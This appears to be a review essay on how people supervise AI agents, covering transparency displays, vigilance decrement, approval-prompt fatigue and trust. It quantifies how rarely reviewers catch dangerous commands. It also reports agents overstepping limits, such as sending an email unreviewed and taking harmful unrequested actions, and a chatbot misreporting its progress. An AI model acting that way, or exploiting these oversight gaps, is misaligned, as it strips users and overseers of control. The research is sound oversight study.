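Showing the steps helped people in the car experiment and overwhelmed them in the studies of finished tasks, but the steps had a different purpose in each. Someone waiting for a route wants to know whether the assistant has understood the request and is still working on it. One short sentence is enough for that, and the person can then forget it. Someone reviewing a finished task has to remember what they originally asked for while searching a list of mostly correct steps for an error that may not exist. Updates that were reassuring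 during the wait add to what they have to read.

The car assistant study also couldn't show whether people's extra trust was justified, because the assistant followed a script and made no planted mistakes. In the last Magentic-UI study, the new interface also made people feel more confident, but the researchers had planted a mix of right and wrong answers, so they could see that people weren't catching more errors. If the car assistant had picked the wrong Mr Bergheim, a driver might have heard the name and stopped it within seconds, or might have trusted it more because it seemed to be explaining itself.

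### Keeping an eye on an agent while doing something else

A test of live updates therefore needs errors for people to find. In *Sidekick*, Chang, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran such a test with 30 people, who solved arithmetic problems while an agent copied students' scores into a spreadsheet. The researchers instructed the agent to make two mistakes in each column of 16 entries. Participants earned 3 points for each correct entry and lost 12 for each wrong one, so they had good reason to check.

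Each participant used three displays. One was an ordinary chat window with the agent's messages. Another added a small window that stayed in view and summarised the agent's progress in text. The third, Sidekick, also showed a screenshot in the small window, which changed from green through yellow and orange to red as failed actions accumulated. The agent paused at red. When people returned to the spreadsheet, Sidekick replayed the agent's recent actions with a spoken summary before the agent continued.

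| | Chat | Text in a small window | Sidekick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in the spreadsheet | 2.51 | 2.32 | 1.31 |
| Spreadsheet score | 78.9 | 68.9 | 98.4 |
| Total score, with arithmetic | 148.3 | 138.9 | 162.6 |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 53.0 | 56.5 | 54.1 |

People left about half as many errors with Sidekick as with either text display, and their arithmetic scores didn't differ significantly. They didn't check the agent significantly more often or for longer with Sidekick. Sidekick's total score was clearly higher than the small text window's, but its lead over plain chat could be due to chance. Trust and workload were about the same with all three displays. Workload was higher, at 63.8, when people did both jobs without an agent.

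This is the best evidence so far that a live display can help people catch an agent's errors without adding to their workload. It also shows that brevity alone isn't enough, because the small text window was also brief but did no better than chat. One person couldn't read the text while working out a sum, and another said the window's unchanging colour "made it seem everything was fine".

Twenty-one participants said the colours helped them step in, but the colours may not explain the whole effect. The window turned yellow only after more than three failed actions in a row, so one mistyped score might not have changed it. The replay may have been more useful for finding such errors, but Chang and colleagues didn't test the parts separately. One participant disliked having so much going on and preferred plain chat, with only a simple colour signal on demand.

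Checking was also unusually easy. People could quickly compare any score with the reference table, and after practising they knew that the agent made mistakes. In the billing task, a comparable error might be a misplaced tax rule, which a screenshot wouldn't show.

### Showing the project instead of the steps

Developers often struggle to tell how a change affects the rest of a program. *Vibe-GUIDE* (Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a graph of the project. Each box represents something the program does, such as tracking budgets, and arrows show how the parts depend on each other. Boxes blink while the agent works on them and stay highlighted after it changes them. In the billing program, a developer might see that a change to refunds had also affected tax reports.

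Sixteen developers each completed three tasks with a coding agent, with each task building on the one before. Eight had the graph beside the chat, and eight had only the chat. Afterwards they answered questions about the program. The table shows the median for each group:

| | With graph | Chat only |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the features they had built (0 to 16) | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| Extra time on later tasks compared with the first | 0.4 minutes | 4.5 minutes |
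| Mental demand (0 to 6) | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Effort (0 to 6) | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Trust in the agent (4 to 20) | 17 | 18 |

The two groups understood the features about equally well but seemed to know different things. Developers with the graph earned more of their points on how parts of the program worked together, while the others earned more of theirs on where the code was. Chou and colleagues suggest this could be a good tradeoff, because a developer can search for a forgotten location more easily than they can work out again how several parts interact.

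The graph group also kept a steadier pace as the project grew. This was the clearest difference in the study, although the researchers hadn't planned to test it and made many comparisons. With eight people per group, the differences in workload and trust are too uncertain to interpret. The lower trust might mean that people were thinking more critically, or just that they found an unfamiliar display confusing. The tasks contained no planted errors, so the study can't show whether slightly lower trust was a good thing.

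The participants' behaviour suggests that the graph helped them find their bearings more than it helped them check the code. They sent 43 of their 47 requests through the chat, and mostly used the graph to open boxes and read about parts of the program. After 19 requests, the graph was updated with the names of the affected parts, and in nine of those cases people looked at one of these parts before making their next request. Several still wanted to see the exact code changes or write their own tests. All eight admitted that they had accepted at least some of the agent's changes without really checking them. The main tasks lasted only 45 minutes, and the test results were in plain view.

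## What happens to attention over a long session of monitoring?

The tasks with the project graph took 45 minutes, but someone who supervises agents for a living might monitor them all day, and most of what they see will be correct. Since the 1940s, psychologists have studied how people watch for rare problems and found that people can start to miss more of them within the first half hour, though they still disagree about why.

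### The vigilance decrement

During the Second World War, British airmen on long flights over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for the blips that marked German submarines. They were well trained and motivated, but they missed more blips the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked for research into the problem, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth built a laboratory test. For two hours, people watched a pointer move round a dial in small jumps, about one a second, and pressed a button when it jumped twice the usual distance.

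According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Academies chapter on keeping tank crews alert, people's accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and more slowly after that. Many later experiments confirmed this vigilance decrement. The fall is usually complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it comes in the first 15. In very demanding tasks, it can begin within the first few minutes. A developer could be past the steepest part of the decline before thinking of a break, though a two-hour test doesn't measure attention in the sixth hour of a working day.

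When the harmless events between signals come faster, people detect fewer signals, and their detection usually falls more steeply over the session. Irregular timing also makes detection worse, because people can't rest between events. Approval prompts from an agent are similarly frequent and irregular. If 60 harmless requests arrive at unpredictable moments in an hour, the user has to look at every one in case it is harmful.

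Experiments on monitoring several things at once have produced contradictory results. In a 1963 experiment, people monitored three displays, and their detection fell from the first signal onward. In others from the same period, people monitored between 6 and 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, although they missed signals throughout. Either result would be a risky basis for predicting how someone will cope with ten agents.

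Practice can prevent the decline in some tasks. The chapter describes a 1981 experiment by Fisk and Schneider in which people practised for several hundred trials, until they recognised signals automatically. Their detection then stayed stable. A developer might similarly learn to recognise a command that deletes a folder, but deciding whether a tax rule is right takes thought every time.

### Exhaustion or boredom?

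The decrement has two main explanations. On the depletion account, monitoring is hard work and uses up mental resources faster than people can restore them. On the boredom account, monitoring demands so little that people's minds wander or they respond without thinking.

The best evidence for depletion is how people feel and how the decline varies with difficulty. Grier et al. (2003) point to the high workload that people report during these tasks. *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (2008), by Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews, adds ultrasound measurements of the brain and reports that people become less engaged and more distressed, especially when the task is harder. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* cites experiments in which more demanding tasks produced a larger decline, and notes that lack of sleep seems to make it worse. *Conflict and control in error monitoring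 during sustained visual discrimination* reports that the decline also tends to be steeper in tasks that rely heavily on working memory. Judging an agent's next step relies heavily on working memory too.

Early versions of the boredom account held that monotony makes people less alert. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* points out that this could explain why detection falls, but not why people find dull tasks tiring and stressful. Later versions, in which attention drifts to unrelated thoughts, can better explain the fatigue and stress.

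*A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement* calls depletion the predominant account but considers the debate open. It tests a compromise in which people keep the same amount of attention but gradually lose control over where it goes.

The disagreement matters for displays because giving people less to read should help if depletion is the main problem, but could make things worse if boredom is. A developer could easily be bored by 40 routine prompts and overloaded by a 300-line change in the same afternoon.

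Checking an AI's work seems to be demanding. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) found that AI help increased people's workload when they were reading code, regardless of the code's size or their experience. They still had to understand the code, but also had to manage the AI and compare its answers with their own understanding. The paper argues that this was more than the effort of operating a tool, because that effort would have disappeared when people stopped using the AI. The result supports the depletion account's claim that the work is demanding, but showing that the extra load makes people miss more errors later would require measurements throughout a long session.

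### Why people miss rare errors

Part of the vigilance decrement may be a growing reluctance to report signals rather than a loss of attention. Many experiments have found this reluctance, which would explain why people raise fewer false alarms as a session goes on, as well as missing more signals. *Vigilance and Target Detection* suggests that people may be learning how rare the signals are and adjusting to it. People get worse at telling signals from other events mainly in very demanding tasks, such as those with faint signals, fast events or a heavy memory load.

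A simple calculation shows how large this effect can be. Suppose each approval prompt gives a reviewer some impression of danger. The impressions vary along a bell curve for harmless prompts and along another for dangerous ones, and the average for dangerous prompts is two standard deviations higher. A reviewer who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should refuse a prompt only when the impression favours danger by more than the odds against it. If one prompt in four is dangerous, those odds are 3 to 1, and if one in 100 is dangerous, they are 99 to 1. The reviewer's eyesight, knowledge and effort are the same in every row of this table:

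| Dangerous prompts | Share of dangerous prompts caught | Dangerous prompts approved, per 1,000 prompts | Harmless prompts refused, per 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 4 | 67% | 82 | 45 |
| 1 in 20 | 32% | 34 | 6 |
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 9 | fewer than 1 |

When dangerous prompts are rare, even a rested, careful reviewer catches a much smaller share of them. A more reliable agent is still safer, because fewer dangerous prompts get through overall, but nearly all of that safety comes from the agent rather than the reviewer.

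The calculation treats approving a dangerous prompt and refusing a harmless one as equally bad, but the first is worse if it deletes a customer database. If it is ten times as bad, the best strategy for the last row is to catch 44% of the dangerous prompts and refuse about 16 harmless ones per 1,000. A reviewer who doesn't know how much damage a command could do has no reason to become that cautious.

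Reviewers respond to how often they see errors. In the 2023 experiment on automation reliability, a fuller display helped people reject bad advice only when bad advice was common. Expectations can also last, as several experiments in the National Academies chapter found that people who had trained with frequent signals detected more of them later, even after the signals became rare.

### Complacency with reliable automation

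People in Mackworth's test had only the dial to watch, but people who supervise machines usually have other work, which produces a different problem. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people use a simple flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored for malfunctions. The system missed some, which the participants were supposed to notice.

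For some people, the system's reliability stayed constant, either high or low. For others, it switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system were substantially worse at noticing its failures, which the researchers called complacency. Since some of the constant systems had low reliability, people may have relaxed partly because the automation was predictable, and not just because it was reliable.

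When people had nothing to do except monitor the system, they noticed its failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability varied. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of later experiments, likewise concludes that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. Complacency therefore seems to be more a decision about where to look than a failure to stay alert. The efficient monitoring in the simulator is consistent with the vigilance decrement, which occurs even when monitoring is the only task, if the simulator's failures were easier to see than a slightly longer jump of a pointer.

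People who use agents often divide their attention in a way that produces complacency because, like most participants in the first Magentic-UI study, many of them want to do something else while the agent works.

Looking away is sometimes reasonable. If a system catches nearly every malfunction and steering needs constant attention, a sensible pilot will mostly steer. To call someone complacent, researchers would have to show that the person looked less often than the risk justified. A missed failure isn't enough to show that, because even someone who checks as often as they should will occasionally miss something.

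### One dangerous command among many harmless ones

A coding agent may ask for permission dozens or hundreds of times a day, nearly always for something harmless, while the developer is trying to think about the project. The largest test of how people respond to these prompts comes from *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), which Anthropic published about its coding agent.

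Anthropic paid 1,053 testers through a research vendor to join a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so the dangerous command could not run.

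Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, caught the dangerous command. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic was arguing for a product change in which software, instead of the user, reviews most of the agent's actions. This automated check caught more of the dangerous commands than people did.

A company in that position benefits if people do badly on the test, so the conditions need a close look. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted files, which probably made them less careful than they would be at work. Knowing that someone was watching may have had the opposite effect. Some may not have recognised the command as dangerous. Planting the command is still a strength of the study, because the researchers knew the right answer. With so many testers, chance could have moved the overall figure by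 only about two percentage points in either direction.

The fall from 17% to 5% is less certain. Each tester saw one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who get through 50 prompts may differ from those who don't. Here is an invented example in which nobody's attention changes:

- 60% of testers are careful, catch 25% of dangerous commands at any time and never reach 50 prompts
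- 40% click quickly, catch 5% at any time and go well past 50 prompts.

Early in the session, the testers catch 17% of dangerous commands on average (60% of 25% plus 40% of 5%). After 50 prompts, only the quick clickers are left, and they catch 5%. Anthropic reported the same figures. The real drop probably comes partly from who stays and partly from some decline within each person, which decades of vigilance research give good reason to expect. But Anthropic doesn't report how many testers reached 50 prompts or whether they differed from the rest, so its figures don't show how much individual testers declined.

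About five in six testers approved the dangerous command even when it came near the start, before a long run of prompts could have worn them down. This early figure is more worrying than the fall. Approval fatigue can't explain these misses if it means a habit that builds up during a session. The testers may have formed the habit in earlier work, or they may never have read such prompts carefully.

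### What users do with prompts at work

Anthropic also reported that ordinary users of Claude Code approve 97% of approval prompts, which the company takes as a sign that many are clicking without reading. That may be true, but the figure is weak evidence for it. If 1% of prompts are harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of them, so a high approval rate could mean that most requests are harmless.

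Users reject 39% of the plans an agent presents and 3% of its approval prompts. Anthropic concludes from this difference that people examine plans more closely. They may well do so, since plans arrive less often and involve decisions the developer cares about. But developers also have more reasons to reject a plan. They may turn down a safe one because they prefer a different approach, while a request to list the files in a folder gives them little to disagree with.

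Many users turn off some or all permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks off, and 62% of users have at some point either worked that way or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let the agent run certain commands without asking, and that share was growing by roughly one percentage point a week.

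These figures are better evidence that people find the prompts annoying than that they approve them without reading. Turning the checks off may be reasonable in some cases, such as when a developer works in a disposable copy of a project where the agent can't do much harm. In other cases, it may come from the same tiredness that leads people to click "yes" without reading. Turning the checks off removes the interruptions, but also the user's last chance to stop a command.

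### Does trust rise as checking falls?

Longer studies of agent users are rare. In one of the few, *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, He, Kim and colleagues (2026) watched 13 people at an industry research lab correct plans for a group of AI agents. Each person worked on eight questions in a session of 70 to 171 minutes, including instructions and questionnaires. A typical question asked for the average number of chapters in the Harry Potter books, and the plan for answering it could contain errors.

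Early on, people redid calculations themselves and read intermediate results. In the second half, they checked less and accepted results that looked plausible. Meanwhile, the researchers report, trust rose from 3.62 to 5.54 on a seven-point scale. They call this combination a "trust-fatigue paradox".

The two trust figures measure different things. Before the session, people rated whether they trusted information from language models to be accurate. Afterwards, they rated whether they trusted the planning tool to make appropriate changes when it automatically merged or split steps. Someone's two ratings could differ without their having changed their mind. For example, a person might distrust a model's facts about university tuition and still trust it to combine two boxes in a diagram.

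The researchers observed the decline in checking but didn't count checks. They attribute it to fatigue, but they also describe people rushing to finish, and people had become familiar with the tool by then. The paper doesn't report whether answers in the second half were worse. The study describes how checking can change over two hours, but it can't show that trust caused the change or that the change did any harm.

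### People who decide to check less

Some people cut back on checking deliberately. Before their experiment on hidden defects, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI about times they had accepted its output without looking closely. The users said this depended on the stakes, how much time they had, how interesting they found the task and how much they trusted the AI. One said they examined an AI's work at first but stopped once it was clearly doing a good job. Another checked high-priority work carefully but used the output for minor tasks largely as it was.

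People didn't always notice that they had stopped checking. One person knew and called it "more of a discipline problem". Another said that when busy, "I might not even realize that I am doing it mindlessly". Several noticed only when something went wrong, including one whose AI cited an article that didn't exist.

These are people's own accounts, so they leave out any lapses that nobody noticed. The later experiment with 36 people shows more clearly what went wrong. In 65 of the 71 tasks with a hidden defect, people did some checking beyond the tests the task required, so few of them had stopped trying. But they produced evidence that would have exposed the defect in only 35 tasks, and in five of those they failed to recognise it.

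One defect was in billing code that ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. People who reran the task's example or asked the agent to check its own work might not have found it. A test with one charge and an equal refund would have revealed it, because the balance should have been zero.

People did better in the second half of the session, after seeing their first results, although measurements from their watches suggested that their bodies were becoming less alert. They did extra checks in roughly 91% of these tasks in both halves, but they recognised the defect 54% of the time in the second half, up from 31%, apparently because their checks were better aimed. Attention may have declined during the session, but learning more than made up for it. Most people who supervise agents don't see their results so quickly.

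Programming knowledge mattered too. The six beginners found 17% of the hidden defects, and the seven advanced programmers found 57%. People who often used agents did no better than those who rarely used them. A beginner may miss a defect while paying full attention, in which case a break or a warning won't help much.

### Four reasons for checking less

People can check less for at least four reasons, and what helps with one may be useless for another. The signs and remedies in this table are inferences from the research above, and nobody has tested them together on users of agents:

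| Reason | Likely sign | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | The person catches more errors again after a rest | Shorter sessions, breaks and less to read |
| Habit | The person approves prompts at once, even when rested | Fewer prompts, so that each one is more likely to matter |
| Trust learned from experience | The person checks less where the agent has done well, and as much as before elsewhere | Clear information about where the agent is less reliable |
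| Time pressure | Checking falls near a deadline and recovers afterwards | Time in the schedule for review |

Fatigue has the most research behind it, but most of that research used simple tasks with dials and lights. Habit could explain why so many of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command near the start of a session. A break would do little to weaken a habit, and extra approval prompts would probably strengthen it by giving people more practice at approving.

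Trust learned from experience is the only one of the four that can make checking more efficient. A developer who has watched an agent write 50 correct tests has good reason to read the next one quickly. But the same trust is risky when the agent does a task it is less good at, or one where a mistake would do more harm, such as changing the refund rules. Telling developers that the agent often gets refund rules wrong would direct their effort there, whereas telling them to trust the agent less would also make them waste effort on the tests.

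Time pressure can be mistaken for fatigue or trust. One person in the interviews described becoming "more mindless" when rushing, because the work just had to get done. In the planning study, people rushed at the end of a long session, when they were also tired and had come to know the tool. A manager who saw only faster approvals couldn't tell whether the team needed a rest, a later deadline or no help.

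## Does transparency make people keep using an agent or give it up?

A developer who checks an agent less may still use it every day. "Continued use" can therefore mean at least three things:

- intention, when the developer tells a researcher that they would use the billing agent again
- return, when they open it the following week without anyone asking
- supervision, when they go on reading its plans, approving its actions and checking its code.

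People's opinion of an agent can easily differ from how much they use or supervise it. Someone can praise an agent and never open it again, or dislike it and use it daily because their employer requires it. Someone can also keep using an agent every day but stop supervising it, and a company that counts only active users would record that as a success.

Transparency could plausibly make people either keep using an agent or give it up. If an agent shows its reasoning and admits doubt, an error is less surprising, and users can see why it happened and which other work it affects, so they might keep trusting the agent. But reading the reasoning takes effort, and it can reveal mistakes that users would never have noticed. In the 2023 experiment on medical questions, first-person hedges improved people's accuracy but made them less willing to use the system. Giving up isn't always bad, since people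 should stop using an agent that isn't good enough.

### Do people abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes?

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) is a major source of the idea that visible errors drive people away. It studied people choosing between a statistical algorithm and a human forecaster. People were especially reluctant to choose the algorithm after seeing it perform, even when they had seen it beat the human. The researchers attributed this to people losing confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake.

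In a 2018 follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, the same researchers found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts slightly. Those people knew nothing about how the algorithm worked, so *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) tested whether showing its logic would also help.

Their 280 participants predicted how many bikes people would rent in a given hour. They could get help from a model, which they knew was wrong by 80 bikes on average. Some saw charts of how each factor, such as temperature, changed the model's predictions. Before starting, 180 of the participants had to choose whether to use the model for all 20 predictions. The table divides those 180 people in two ways:

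| | Chose to use the model |
|---|---|
| Could not adjust its predictions | 51.1% |
| Could adjust them by up to 50 bikes | 73.9% |
| Did not see the charts | 60.2% |
| Saw the charts | 63.9% |

Being able to adjust the predictions made a clear difference, but the charts made no significant difference. A rough calculation suggests that the charts' true effect could be anywhere from a decrease of 11 points to an increase of 18, so the experiment doesn't rule out a useful benefit. The charts also described the model in general, and people saw them only once. A developer who reads why the billing agent changed a particular refund rule gets more specific information. Because people chose before they had seen the model make any mistakes, the experiment can't show whether transparency helps people keep trusting a model after it makes a mistake.

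People may also react less strongly to errors than the 2015 work suggests. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, had 577 US adults watch an AI tool attempt ten diagrams. The tool got one, three or five of them wrong. People then bid for the chance to use it on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success:

| Errors seen | Average bid | Value of one attempt at the same error rate |
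|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| 3 in 10 | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 5 in 10 | 21 cents | 25 cents |

The last column is a simple calculation, such as 90% of 50 cents in the first row. Bids fell by 6 cents while the calculated value fell by 20, so people did not overreact to the extra errors. Their bids were low even after one error, possibly because they had to write the instructions themselves or disliked the risk of losing money. No group saw a flawless tool, so the experiment can't show how much the first error lowers bids. Whether the tool failed on easy or hard diagrams made no significant difference.

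### What do people say after one session?

Interviews with 18 college students who were shown KRIYA, a prototype AI companion for health data, give some support to both predictions about transparency (Zhu, Yoo and colleagues, 2026, *Designing KRIYA*). KRIYA suggests reasons for a low step count, such as long meetings, and estimates the chance that tomorrow's count will fall within a chosen range.

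Several students said they could accept occasional mistakes if KRIYA made its uncertainty clear. "It's fine if it's not right all the time," one said, as long as it presented a guess as a guess. They were less forgiving when they imagined it misreading the step count itself or drawing conclusions about things they hadn't told it.

But some students also found the uncertainty hard to understand. One couldn't tell where a figure of 30% came from. Another wanted to click once and be done, and said it felt like there was "a lot going on". Showing a probability could therefore make users more forgiving of a wrong guess but also make the app too tiring to use on a busy day.

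The students used KRIYA in a single one-hour session with invented data and scripted replies. It never made a mistake that mattered to them, so they could only predict what they would tolerate.

Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor*, gave students an agent that actually did things. Twenty computer science undergraduates used OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent, for five tasks in a session of about 45 minutes. They rated each task from 1 to 5:

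| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted it to ask before acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which assignment file to submit | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The agent sent the email without showing it to the students first, and all 20 objected. Even one who had told it to send the email thought it should have stopped for a review. Pochampally and colleagues use the term "delegation regret" for people's unhappiness that the agent acted without permission, even when they think it did the work well.

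Some of the drop in trust may reflect worse work, since students also rated the email the least successful task. Worse work doesn't easily explain why they wanted approval so much more often for the email. The researchers considered the submission check more serious, but in that task the agent only recommended a file, which the student could check before doing anything. The email went to another person and nobody could take it back, and the study can't separate the effects of those two features.

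The students were still willing to use agents after the experience. Their average agreement that they would use OpenClaw in future with the right safeguards was 4.45 out of 5, although that condition makes it easy to agree. Nine said they would restrict it to low-risk personal tasks, and seven would use it for many everyday tasks. People may therefore keep using an agent but stop trusting it with their email, and a count of returning users would not show that change.

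### What happens over weeks or months?

The experiments and interviews described so far each lasted one session, so they show what people chose or intended that day, not whether they came back. Research on supervising coding agents has the same problem. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), for example, is based on 40-minute sessions and calls for studies that follow developers for longer.

*Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) describes a field study by Kahr and colleagues in which logistics professionals came to trust an AI over time, even though they recognised its flaws. The findings suggested that lasting trust depends on transparency and consistency as well as performance. This gives some support to the idea that openness helps trust survive errors, but rising trust doesn't show that people used the AI more or checked its output well.

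*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed people in three waves. Respondents came to see AI as more reliable but became more cautious about how it handled their data. The waves had only 21, 36 and 23 people, so some of the change could come from differences in who answered.

Other research suggests that trust may not be the main reason people return. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore. Between April and June 2025, the participants recorded video diaries and gave interviews of about two hours, and twelve gave another interview later. The researchers define "agency" as a person's ability to shape their own life and surroundings.

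People who felt that AI had increased their agency generally kept using it after errors, even serious ones. One business owner asked a chatbot to make a presentation for investors. It told her several times that it was almost finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting. She kept using it because she felt it had helped her with much bigger things, including leaving a religious cult. A medical student who received a made-up figure in some investment advice laughed it off, saying he had never trusted the AI in the first place.

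Beacock and colleagues conclude that users' perceived gains in agency often outweighed errors, and that people did not need AI to be reliable to keep using it. If so, a display that makes an agent seem more trustworthy could have little effect on whether people return. But the evidence is people's own explanations, not a statistical test of what predicted their use. The researchers also recruited only daily users, so they could not hear from anyone who had quit over an error. One participant used AI often without feeling that it had increased his agency, so some people evidently return for other reasons.

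The study, which Google funded, was also mainly about chatbots. A late presentation is easier to forgive than customer records deleted by an agent. People can also keep using AI while dropping a particular product, as one participant did when he switched to DeepSeek after ChatGPT got stuck on his task.

### Exhausted by the AI, or by the job?

People can stop using a chatbot at home whenever they like, but an employee who finds an agent exhausting may have to keep using it. Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* reports that more employers are making AI use mandatory, and that some measure it in performance reviews.

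In March 2026, researchers from Boston Consulting Group and the University of California, Riverside published *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"*, a survey of 1,488 full-time US workers. Among those who used AI, 14% said they had at some point experienced mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond their cognitive capacity. Some described mental fog, slower decisions and headaches.

The survey linked this exhaustion to several other problems:

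- Work that required close oversight of AI took up to 14% more mental effort and went with 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload, according to the CHRO Association, a group for heads of human resources.
- People with "brain fry" reported 11% more minor errors and 39% more major ones, according to iHeart's *Study Warns Overusing AI Can Give Workers 'Brain Fry'* (2026).
- Among people with "brain fry", 34% intended to leave their employer, compared with 25% of other workers, according to Fortune (2026).

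These are correlations from a consultancy's survey in which people reported their own fatigue and errors and judged for themselves whether AI had caused the fatigue. A demanding job could lead to heavy AI oversight, tiredness, mistakes and a wish to leave, even if the oversight caused none of the other three. 14% of AI users is at most about 208 people, so the figures on errors and quitting describe a fairly small group.

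The survey asked about people's intention to quit their jobs, and someone who resigns may use the same agent at their next company. It therefore can't show that tired people abandon agents. It also didn't compare displays that showed more or less reasoning.

BCG says AI can also help people avoid emotional exhaustion when it takes over repetitive tasks. According to the CHRO Association, this kind of use was associated with less burnout but not less mental fatigue. For example, a developer might be glad to hand over routine tests but still find it tiring to check the agent's work.

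### Keeping the agent but supervising it less

Developers do return to coding agents. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, but that average leaves out people who have given it up.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 current users of coding agents, who had typically used them for about a year. Most (83%) said agents reduced their workload, but 63% found at least half of the ten supervision activities in the survey very or extremely demanding. Half the developers reported both. They had trouble understanding code they hadn't written, keeping track of changes across files and sessions, and judging whether the output was correct.

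These developers apparently found the benefits worth the effort. The survey included only people who still used agents, so it can't show how many others decided the benefits weren't worth it.

Some of the developers had cut back on supervision. Nearly two thirds (64%) often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. This was almost as common among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code (61%) as among the others (67%). For individual types of action, the share of all developers who did this ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

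Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make people more careful. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who gave agents more independence also tended to approve more actions without close review, and they didn't use more safeguards.

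Developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly what changed in the code, were, however, less likely to approve four of the seven types of action without careful review. Diffs may have given them something concrete to check, or careful people may simply do both. When the researchers asked what would make developers give agents more independence, more than half of the responses included requests for clear limits, visible actions or changes that people could undo. Greater transparency might therefore lead people to hand over more work without checking any more than before.

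The survey relied on what developers said about themselves. Anthropic has records of what users did, which it published in February 2026 as *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*:

| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent needs no manual approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns in which the user interrupts the agent | 5% | About 9% |

The Decoder reports that the change in approvals comes at roughly 750 sessions of experience. Anthropic interprets it as a sign that experienced users supervise differently, letting the agent run and stepping in when something needs correcting.

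That is plausible, but interruptions could rise without anyone paying more attention. Someone who approves every action can stop the agent by refusing one, but once they turn approvals off, they have to interrupt it. Some of the change may also come from which users stayed, as in Anthropic's test of approval prompts. The figures don't show whether users interrupted at the right moments, or compare people who saw more of the agent's reasoning with people who saw less.

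People may also intervene less because the agent has improved. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. In records from other companies' agents, though, people were involved in some way in a larger share of actions on the simplest tasks (87%) than on highly complex ones (67%), perhaps because approving every step of a long task is impractical.

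The February figures come from an older version of the product. Since August 14, 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several plans have used an automated check by default, so many new users may never form the habit of approving each action. Anthropic compared manual approval with the automated check in sessions from May and June that its safety system had flagged. A seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Flagged sessions aren't typical, and people may have chosen different settings for different kinds of work. Still, the comparison suggests that users can stop approving every action without making the agent more dangerous, if something else checks those actions.

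## How should displays be designed for people with limited attention?

Even if software can check most of an agent's actions, the designer still has to decide which ones a person should review. The user's attention is limited, so each interruption should be useful enough to justify the distraction.

### When to interrupt

A simple rule is to interrupt the user if:

chance of a serious error × chance the user catches it × loss avoided > cost of the interruption

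Suppose the billing agent wants to run a command that would take the developer four hours to repair if it went wrong, and reading the approval prompt takes 10 seconds. Anthropic's testers caught about 14% of dangerous commands. At that rate, the prompt saves an average of 2,016 seconds (14% of four hours) when the command would go wrong, so it saves time overall only if the chance of an error is above 10 in 2,016, or about 0.5%. At the 5% catch rate that Anthropic reported after 50 or more prompts, the chance must be above about 1.4%.

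It can make sense to show fewer prompts to developers who are catching fewer errors, because a prompt they approve without reading takes up time and prevents no errors.

These numbers are only an illustration. Deleting customer records could do far more harm than losing four hours of work, which would justify a prompt even if an error were much less likely. An interruption also usually takes more time than reading the prompt. If the developer needs another two minutes to resume their work, the break-even chance of an error at a 14% catch rate rises from 0.5% to 6.4%.

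Each prompt may also make the user less likely to catch the next error. Suppose the fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's test happened steadily within each person over 50 prompts, and that 20 more prompts remain, each with a 1% chance of error. One extra prompt now would then add about 7 seconds to the expected loss later, on top of the 10 seconds it takes to read. The 7-second estimate is probably too high, because some of the fall may have come from differences between testers.

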